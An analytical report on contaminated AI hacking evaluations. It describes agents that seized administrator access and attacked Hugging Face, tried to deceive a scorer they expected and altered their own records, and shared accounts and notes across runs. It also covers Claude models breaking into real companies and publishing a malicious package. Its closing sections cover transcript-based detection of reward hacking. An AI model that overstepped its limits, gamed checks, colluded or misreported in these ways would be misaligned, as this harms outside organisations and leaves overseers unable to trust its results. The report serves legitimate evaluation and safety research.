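The notes began in training. On May 12 an agent needed a database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence for what followed:

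| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through the store |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gain administrator access to the store |
| July 4 | Heavy agent traffic makes the store unavailable |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI finds the intrusion, closes the known holes and rebuilds the store |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
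| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it stops the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, on-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. They fixed a security problem, and the rebuild erased the old notes only as a side effect. When testing resumed, agents could still write to the store and read from it.

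The June evaluation was also contaminated. METR read one transcript from June 26, in which an agent discovered that other agents with different tasks were trading help. Any ExploitGym scores from that period are open to the same doubts as the July scores.

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. The main board opened late on July 8 with a plea for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and found that more than 90 percent joined the attack.

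### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym uses weaknesses from real software, and some of them can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. The agent that started the main board was assigned one of these. The bug affected only data that the program then threw away, so it could not reveal the flag.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark, though OpenAI had not deliberately set impossible tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents cheat when they are stuck, as one did on AISI's misconfigured task.

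Some of the difference may be due to time. An agent that solves its task submits an answer and stops, while an agent with an impossible task can keep going until its budget runs out, so it has longer to find the board. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board. Neither comparison holds the other factor constant. Separating the effects of time and solvability would require comparing agents that worked equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

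"Never solved" and "impossible" are also different categories. ExploitGym's creators told abstatisticalconsulting that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable in the standard configuration. If that is right, about 270 to 360 of OpenAI's 898 tasks are impossible, yet only 198 had never received a correct answer. This estimate of impossible tasks may be too high, or OpenAI's version may differ from the published one, which abstatisticalconsulting puts at 869 tasks. Some of OpenAI's earlier passes may also have been cheated. A correct flag on an impossible task can't come from the intended attack, so any passes on impossible tasks would be worth checking.

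### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's opening, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

Many agents held back because they expected a further check. Some had used their internet access to read the benchmark's paper and public code, which require the scorer to also confirm that the agent used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents didn't know that. They concluded that an AI model would read their transcripts, find where the flag first appeared and fail any agent that had obtained it some other way.

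Agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag. A poisoned agent could stage a convincing attack later, but the flag would still appear earlier in its transcript. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. In large projects on the board, agents tried to make a pass look legitimate or to remove the earlier evidence. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about the scorer.

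In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were looking for test solutions. METR had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 percent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, an agent that already has the correct flag has little use for a stolen solution, so METR's account better explains why agents kept going.

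In Dreadnode's experiment, telling agents that evaluators were watching reduced cheating. Expecting a check had a more mixed effect on the ExploitGym agents. It kept many of them from submitting a flag they hadn't earned, but it also led agents to spend days working on deceiving the scorer instead of cheating quickly. OpenAI found that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they got the right flag. One likely reason for the difference is that Dreadnode's challenges all had honest solutions, whereas many of the ExploitGym agents had no honest way to pass.

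### What happened to the scores

OpenAI says that none of this improved the agents' scores. That is true of their efforts to satisfy a check that did not exist, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. An agent that gave up on these efforts and submitted the flag it had computed would have passed by cheating. METR did not carefully investigate what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, so the number of such passes is unknown.

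Cooperation also affected runs in which no agent was trying to cheat the scorer. In the board's first hours, agents mostly used it to help one another find valid solutions, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams. A team member might pass by using exactly the weakness that the task specified, but the scorer would record what several agents had achieved together as the work of one.

Other runs probably scored too low. Agents sometimes risked their own tasks to gather information for the group, and coordinators recruited volunteers who were nearly out of budget or already "poisoned". One volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its environment and promised to report back, but it never did. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't have solved its task. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at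 the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs before they could submit anything.

Some agents tried to change the test itself. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and placed them in the store to get the test environment to load them instead of the originals. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded one. If one had, a later agent could have unknowingly solved an easier task without trying to cheat.

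The attack on Hugging Face is also an imperfect measure of hacking ability. It showed that the models could break into a real company's systems, which no ExploitGym score could have shown. But METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone, so the attack overstates what one run could do.

### Carry-over through the shared store

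METR could match many messages to the agents that wrote them and the agents that acted on them, which shows that agents influenced one another's runs. About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with exactly the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of findings. The new agent read that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, and it decided not to repeat that work. Its run therefore did not measure an attempt at the task from scratch.

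The newcomer then coordinated other agents, many of which had different tasks. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments traceable to the newcomer. This contamination was wider than the version-history leak in Anthropic's internal tests, because an agent on OpenAI's board could benefit from earlier work even if no agent had attempted its task before.

The notes also outlasted the runs that produced them. Agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 found a board already in use. When an agent's container reset, the agent lost its recent memory but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Starting each run in a clean container could not prevent this while the containers shared a store. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and rebuilding the store would not have removed those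 files.

After July 13, a new group of agents found the board and began signing their messages with a method that earlier agents had devised. METR saw the signed messages but did not investigate them because they fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI reports a more serious case from July 19, in which agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. This is a particularly clear case of contamination between runs, although OpenAI's account is the only source for it.

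It is far less clear how much the notes changed pass rates. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with agents that had the same budgets but no access to the board. The agents that never found the board aren't a fair comparison, because they probably had easier tasks or less time. An evaluator also can't average the contaminated runs as if they were independent.

### Carry-over through training

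Rebuilding the store on July 6 erased the notes but did not change the models. According to OpenAI, the internal model's agents had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Any habits this training had rewarded could therefore reappear in an environment with no trace of the original runs.

OpenAI found several hacks that had earned reward in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It gained access to the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time from there and received a positive reward, although the task was broken and the agent had gone far outside what its designers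 intended.

OpenAI then used AI monitors to review a training run that had contributed to the internal model. Attempts to probe the environment in forbidden ways became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began with legitimate training in teamwork. Agents had learned to cooperate through an official tool, and some went on to cooperate through whatever shared service they could find.

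The evidence that training rewarded particular hacks is strong, since OpenAI had the transcripts and the rewards. The evidence that those rewards caused the events of July is weaker, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. Unlike the Qwen team's curves, OpenAI's charts include no comparison with a model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes fixed. Part of the increase in the charts may also reflect growing competence.

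The events of July 8 are consistent with a learned habit. Agents started one message board that day, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, started the main one. The idea seems to have come easily to these agents. But the founder of the main board didn't ask for help in the store until seven hours after discovering that it could write there, and several agents reacted to the board with astonishment. A capable agent stuck for hours in a shared system might have thought of leaving a message without any relevant training. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also used the board, which suggests that the internal model's training was not the only cause, though they may just have joined what others had built.

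OpenAI could remove the notes by wiping the store, and did so by accident on July 6. A habit learned in training stays with the model in every later evaluation, even in a clean environment. But the habit does not make runs depend on one another the way shared notes do. Two isolated runs of a model with a habit of cheating can still be independent attempts by that model.

### The METR and Redwood review

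Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from a review by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, many of which were fragments of files.

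The reviewers could trace a much larger share of messages on their third visit than on their second. On the second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, and when they sampled messages from the board, they could identify the writers of only a minority of those about Hugging Face. OpenAI's own check put the coverage at roughly 30 percent. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly every transcript that mentioned the main board in the relevant week. The reviewers then drew 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and found a likely source for six more.

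The final set therefore includes nearly all the agents that used the board, but few others. It can show how agents behaved after finding the board, but not how they differed from the great majority that never found it.

People could not have read this much material in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was wrong, as when one agent overlooked a large amount of data and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate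 lies but says it might have missed them.

The figure of 70,000 messages and files on the board is fairly reliable because it comes from OpenAI's copy of the store and simple pattern matching. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an AI classifier that searched the transcripts for signs of participation, and the breakdown of motives is less certain still. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had altered, apparently only in small and obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler changes.

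OpenAI also set limits on the review. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had responded. The reviewers could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says that no important information was removed without disclosure. METR also discloses that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its wording, but it stands by its conclusions.

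### Whether the incident was an outlier

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and supporting software from those products cut the rate at which a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs where OpenAI tested it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

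In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found OpenAI's report disappointing and short on self-reflection, especially about its decisions and safety culture. OpenAI sees the incident as a rare coincidence, but thezvi thinks the agents did what people had predicted AI agents would do. However, thezvi also points out that most of the agents in the test never found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent found it.

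The behaviour was rare among all the agents, since few found the board, but common among the board's established users, most of whom joined the attack once it began. The circumstances were not very unusual, because hard benchmarks often contain broken tasks and developers increasingly let agents run for days. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. The break-in at Hugging Face may have been exceptional, but contamination between runs had already happened in training and in the June evaluation.

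The argument about product safeguards is relevant to customers but does little to solve the measurement problem, because evaluators deliberately switch off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do. A hundredfold reduction might also protect less than it seems to when agents can communicate. It would cut 700 attackers to seven if each agent decided independently, but a single agent started the main board and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that others then used.

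An evaluator can tighten isolation and monitoring without making the model less capable at its task. OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs but not these evaluations. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also removed the shared package store from its research containers.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping or asking for clarification. Because ExploitGym scores only flags, an agent would have passed an impossible task by submitting a computed flag but failed it by correctly reporting that it was impossible.

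## The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs and Anthropic's review of its own

OpenAI could erase its agents' notes because it owned the package store that held them. Later in July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute left messages and a working account on GitHub, where resetting the test machines could not remove them. At about the same time, Anthropic searched its records and found that agents in four runs of one test had broken into the same real company. Both organisations had set up their runs as separate attempts, but evidence in both cases suggests that some runs may have affected others.

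### Ten runs out of 122

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking skills, with one it already used. From July 25 to 28, it tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to break into the network and complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had allowed agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

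In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 "unsanctioned" actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI gives enough detail to divide them by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates aren't comparable with those in AISI's cheating study, which counted any forbidden shortcut.

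If the 43 Mythos 5 runs were independent, nine affected runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent. However, AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent searched the web for names from the fictional network, found chance matches and concluded that a real open-source project was part of the exercise. During a 34.5-hour run, it used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

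AISI had also made mistakes in some prompts, which made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt ruled out the intended way into the network. This fits the pattern in METR's tests and in ExploitGym, where agents cheated most when they were stuck. But the prompt mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour when agents had the instructions they needed.

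The faulty prompts also affect how the scores should be interpreted. An agent that obeyed a prompt ruling out the only way in was bound to fail, so its failure does not measure its hacking skill.

### An account that passed between runs

The carry-over started in a different Mythos 5 run. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent in that run created 145 GitHub repositories and made a public post that exposed an access credential for its account. Agents in other runs found the credential and took control of the account. They then used a shared repository as a message board and, Gooding reports, left operating instructions there for one another.

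NeuralTrust, a security company, adds that some of these agents thought they had found a competitor's account, and others recognised the work of another copy of themselves. One wrote ground rules for the agents sharing the account.

The carry-over also occurred between different companies' models. Chaos Labs reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent found the credential, used the Mythos 5 account and then set up its own outside services. AISI attributes both of Sol's unsanctioned actions to a single run, probably this one. If so, the only Sol run in the table resulted from something Mythos 5 had left behind, and Sol might otherwise have had none.

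Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may also have inherited the account. The number of agents that started misbehaving without a lead from another run could therefore be well below ten, and the range of 11 to 35 percent is too narrow. The table still shows which models took unsanctioned actions in this test, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much more often Mythos 5 would do so than Sol if each run were properly isolated.

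The order of the runs is only partly clear. The run that created the account came before the takeovers, but AISI describes the agents as "being assessed simultaneously", so many of the runs overlapped. Two agents running at once can influence each other, since the one that left a message may still be running when the other replies. Runs that began before the first message appeared may also have found it later, so an evaluator can't treat them all as uncontaminated.

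It is also unclear how the account affected scores. A working account can save an agent a lot of work. In one of Anthropic's incidents, described below, Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to publish a software package after deciding to do so, mostly because it struggled to register an account. But AISI's challenge did not require a GitHub account, so inheriting one may have distracted agents more than it helped them.

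AISI used automated tools to search all 122 transcripts, which contain 212,840 messages according to Gooding, and experts then read selected material. AISI should therefore be able to identify the runs that used the account, but its public summary doesn't list them or state whether AISI discarded their results or repeated the runs. AISI also stopped every active run within an hour of the security alert on July 28, so some apparent failures may only be unfinished runs.

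Contaminated or unfinished runs could also distort the comparison between the two ranges, which was the purpose of the exercise. If one range had more of these runs, it could appear harder or easier than it is.

### Why a reset could not remove the leftovers

The account, messages and code repositories were on GitHub's servers, so resetting the test machine did not remove them. The shopping pages that search agents created during BrowseComp persisted in the same way, but they contained only queries and guesses. AISI's agents also left working access to an account, so later agents could use the account as well as read what was there.

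AISI notified GitHub before it published its findings. The two organisations then removed what the agents had left behind and informed the GitHub users the agents had contacted. GitHub also suspended the shared account, and Gooding reports that Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. The test must still have been running when Mythos 5 appealed, so any agents that looked for the account after the suspension would have faced different conditions from those that found it earlier, even though AISI had changed nothing.

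Traces remain even after the originals are removed, because news reports now describe the incident and give the range's name, "Doing Life". Other people may also have copied the code or discussed it elsewhere. The agent in the 34.5-hour run went wrong after searching the web for names from its task. A future agent that does the same might find reports of the earlier runs and infer that it is being tested.

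### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. In four of the six, Claude had broken into the same organisation.

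The tests came from Irregular, a company that builds hacking evaluations. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

The first search had missed some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents again and no others as serious:

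| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its target unreachable |

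Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has the opportunity. Most runs may have offered no such opportunity, and Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it made of the affected tasks. Opus 4.7 broke into the company in four runs, which would be every run if it attempted the task only four times, but 1 percent of runs if it attempted the task 400 times.

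### Whether the four break-ins were independent

The four Opus 4.7 runs used the same task, with the same unfortunate company name and open connection. Shared conditions alone don't make runs dependent, but four runs of one faulty task are much better evidence about that task than about how Opus 4.7 behaves in general. They are closer to one observation than to four for judging how often the model would attack a real company in other circumstances.

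The runs may also have influenced one another directly. Inside the company's system, the model found users such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. "CTF" stands for capture the flag, so an agent that saw the name would have reason to think the company was part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, in two of the four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise.

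An agent probably couldn't see the list of users until it had broken in, so these accounts are unlikely to explain why each run attacked the company. They could help explain why a run continued, though. The four decisions to attack might be independent even if the later decisions were not.

Earlier runs could also have changed the system that later runs encountered. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 deleted a user account and continued until the company's system stopped responding.

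Anthropic doesn't show that the suspicious accounts came from these four runs, and it doesn't give the order of the runs. It describes each as a single instance of Claude working in isolation. That is accurate in that Claude didn't try to coordinate with other agents, but one agent can influence another through what it leaves behind, without either intending it. Comparing when the accounts were created with when the runs took place would help establish whether the runs created them.

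None of the four runs stopped after recognising that the company was real. Even if the runs were independent, this would not show how often Opus 4.7 stops, because a run that stopped before breaking in would not have counted as an incident.

### Replaying the original transcripts

To learn more from so few runs, Anthropic had the models continue many times from particular points in the transcripts. It also edited what the models had just seen to find out which information changed their behaviour.

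Opus 4.7 continued to access the real company's system in about 69 percent of unedited replays. With an added registration record showing that the company was a long-established business, the rate was 67 percent. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended much more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the company was real.

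Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements as the model's beliefs and judged the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It showed each piece of evidence from the transcript, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1 percent of its actions.

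Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent. But it still went ahead in about 45 percent of them, much the same as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22 percent of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

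The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic cautiously noted that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. Anthropic thinks the original decision to stop may have been lucky. The model had further opportunities to stop, so it might still have done so eventually.

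Replays have their own bias, because a model that has already been attacking a system tends to continue. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also replayed some of the transcripts with newer models. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay of the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never declined in replays of the internal model's transcript. In both cases it was continuing from another model's actions, so neither result shows how it would have behaved if it had started the task itself.

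### The simulated replication

Anthropic therefore built a new hacking task that models could attempt from the beginning. The flag lay outside the permitted area, on a simulated internet, so no honest solution existed. An AI auditor ran the surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The rates below are based on 150 runs:

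| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an exception, and the table doesn't show steady improvement across generations. The older models' lower rates may be partly due to weaker hacking skills.

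Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 expressed the same belief in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computer systems were real but assumed the people were bots or actors.

All of these models were right that the situation was artificial, but Mythos 5 was wrong when it made the same claim in the original incident. The simulation therefore can't distinguish a model that has correctly spotted a fake environment from one that calls any environment fake when that helps with its task. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that its simulations are sometimes recognizable as fake, for example when messages from supposed humans read like AI writing.

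Two models can also have the same low rate of harm for different reasons. Suppose one model concludes that it is in a simulation in 40 percent of runs and acts harmfully in 80 percent of those. Another concludes this in 80 percent of runs and acts harmfully in 40 percent of those. Both have an overall rate of 32 percent, but the first is more dangerous if it mistakes a real system for a simulation. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did.

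Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. None of the eight standard models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs. OpenAI's account of how training may have contributed to the real attack includes no comparison of this kind. Anthropic's result supports the idea that rewarding hacks makes such attacks more likely, but it doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI.

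The replication of the hacking task shows that Mythos 5's behaviour was more than a single unlucky run. Under similar pressure, it took harmful actions most of the time, and far more often than the other models facing the same kind of auditor. But the 82 percent figure is not the probability of the original incident, because the auditor adapted to each model and actively sought bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed environment.

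The replication also can't show what Mythos 5 believed when it published the package. The replays suggest that its stated belief had little influence on what it did, at least until the evidence became unmistakable. Testing this in fresh runs would require an environment that the model couldn't distinguish from the real internet, which Anthropic can't yet build reliably.

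## How well cheating can be detected from transcripts and outputs

Anthropic's first search of its transcripts for attacks on real systems missed an incident that the company found by accident weeks later. Most published cheating rates depend on similar searches. Researchers can test a search on transcripts where they already know which agents cheated. In these tests, AI judges do well on short examples but miss considerably more cheating in long agent runs.

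### What each method can see

| Method | What it finds best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests, which the agent never sees | Code that fits only the visible checks | A copied solution passes them |
| Comparison with known solutions | Copying | An honest solution may look the same |
| Search for implausible scores | Tampering with the scorer | A pass on a pass-or-fail task looks ordinary |
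| Fixed rules over tool calls | Known routes, such as visits to a site that hosts answers | Anything the author of the rules didn't foresee |
| AI judge reading the transcript | Exploits that nobody listed in advance | Errors in long transcripts |
| Reading the chain of thought | Intentions that leave no trace in the actions | The reasoning may be missing or uninformative |
| Human review | Disputed cases | Cost, and limited knowledge of the task |

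Held-out tests, comparisons with known solutions and searches for odd scores need only the agent's output, so they still work when a developer withholds the transcript. A login system that refuses only the two test cases would fail a held-out third case. But a bug fix copied from GitHub is a real fix, so it will pass any fair test. Comparing the agent's code with the published fix can reveal the copying, though the two may also match because a simple bug has only one natural fix or because the model remembered the fix from training.

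METR found many of o3's hacks because the scores were implausibly high. But a high score can also have an innocent cause. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design new benchmarks, and models got near-perfect scores on one of them. An AI reviewer discovered that some answers had leaked into files the models could read. Li and colleagues point out that a benchmark that is too easy would produce the same scores, so nobody could have found the leak from the scores alone.

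Fixed rules are programs that search an agent's commands and web requests for patterns, such as a benchmark's name in a web address. They cost little to run, give the same result every time and can cover millions of transcripts. An AI judge costs more but can take context into account, such as whether the task allowed a web search. Evaluators often combine the two. Dreadnode, for example, used a pattern search to catch cases its AI judge had missed.

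People usually judge the hard cases, some of which require expert knowledge. In a competition to train a small language model quickly, agents reached the target in ways that looked like ordinary optimisation. Li and colleagues report that METR needed the competition's maintainer to tell legitimate improvements from fragile ones.

Every method that relies on transcripts also depends on the record being accurate, and agents in the ExploitGym runs had altered some of their own records. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute, because the models AISI questioned often didn't admit what they had done.

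### METR's labelled runs

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need runs already labeled as cheating or honest. METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, mostly working on METR's own software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts.

The collection includes 103 reward hacks that models committed without being told to, and 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless. In another 1,505 runs, METR had told the model to misbehave, mostly by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed runs are harmless but expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong. Those roughly 490 mislabeled runs would far outnumber the known unprompted hacks, so METR tested its judges only on reviewed runs.

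Each judge read a transcript in chunks and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR summarises the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

An evaluator also has to choose a score above which a run counts as suspicious. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5 percent of honest runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best judges caught 87 percent of the reward hacks and 78 percent of the sandbagging. If the 87 percent figure is based on all 103 unprompted hacks, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 79 to 92 percent.

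In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true running time. Although the agent had written a comment describing the trick, OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its legitimate improvements. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other means to find a few obvious hacks that its judges had missed.

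The 87 percent figure may be too optimistic for new runs because of how METR found its examples. It looked for odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had AI models classify transcripts. A hack that none of these methods could find never entered the collection, so it can't count as a miss. METR warns that models may be capable of much subtler behaviour than its examples show, and that the proportion of hacks in MALT isn't an estimate of how often models hack.

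### Eleven datasets in RH-Detect

A judge that does well on one collection may do badly on another. To test this, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, put material from MALT and ten other public datasets into a common format, for a total of 92,761 entries. Most are multiple-choice questions, including tests of whether a model tells users what they want to hear. The main experiment used 5,021 free-form examples from six of the datasets:

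| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Short tasks, each with a hacked and an honest answer |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 1,605 | Answers to coding problems and literary questions |
| TRACE | 517 | Long coding-agent transcripts with simulated tools |
| MALT | 419 | METR's agent transcripts |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | An arithmetic game whose checking program the agent can alter |
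| Matonski's reward-hacking prompts | 100 | Deceptive shortcuts |

Quan and colleagues kept each dataset's own labels, which came from people, an AI judge or a fixed rule. Careless labels can therefore make a good detector look bad. The labels also define reward hacking broadly. *RH-Detect* takes 286 positive examples from MALT, where METR had found only 103 unprompted reward hacks, and it includes runs labelled as sabotage, in which the agent wasn't trying to score well.

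Six inexpensive models acted as judges, without any special training. Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable before the MALT test, which leaves five with complete results. Accuracy is the percentage of examples that a judge classified correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of honest examples that it flagged:

| Judge | AUROC | Accuracy | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
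|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The overall accuracy mostly reflects the easier material, since School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien's dataset supply 73 percent of the examples. MALT and TRACE are closest to a real agent evaluation because they are the two collections of long, multi-step runs with tools. On these, the four stronger judges were 11 to 16 points less accurate, mostly because they missed more hacks. The share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points.

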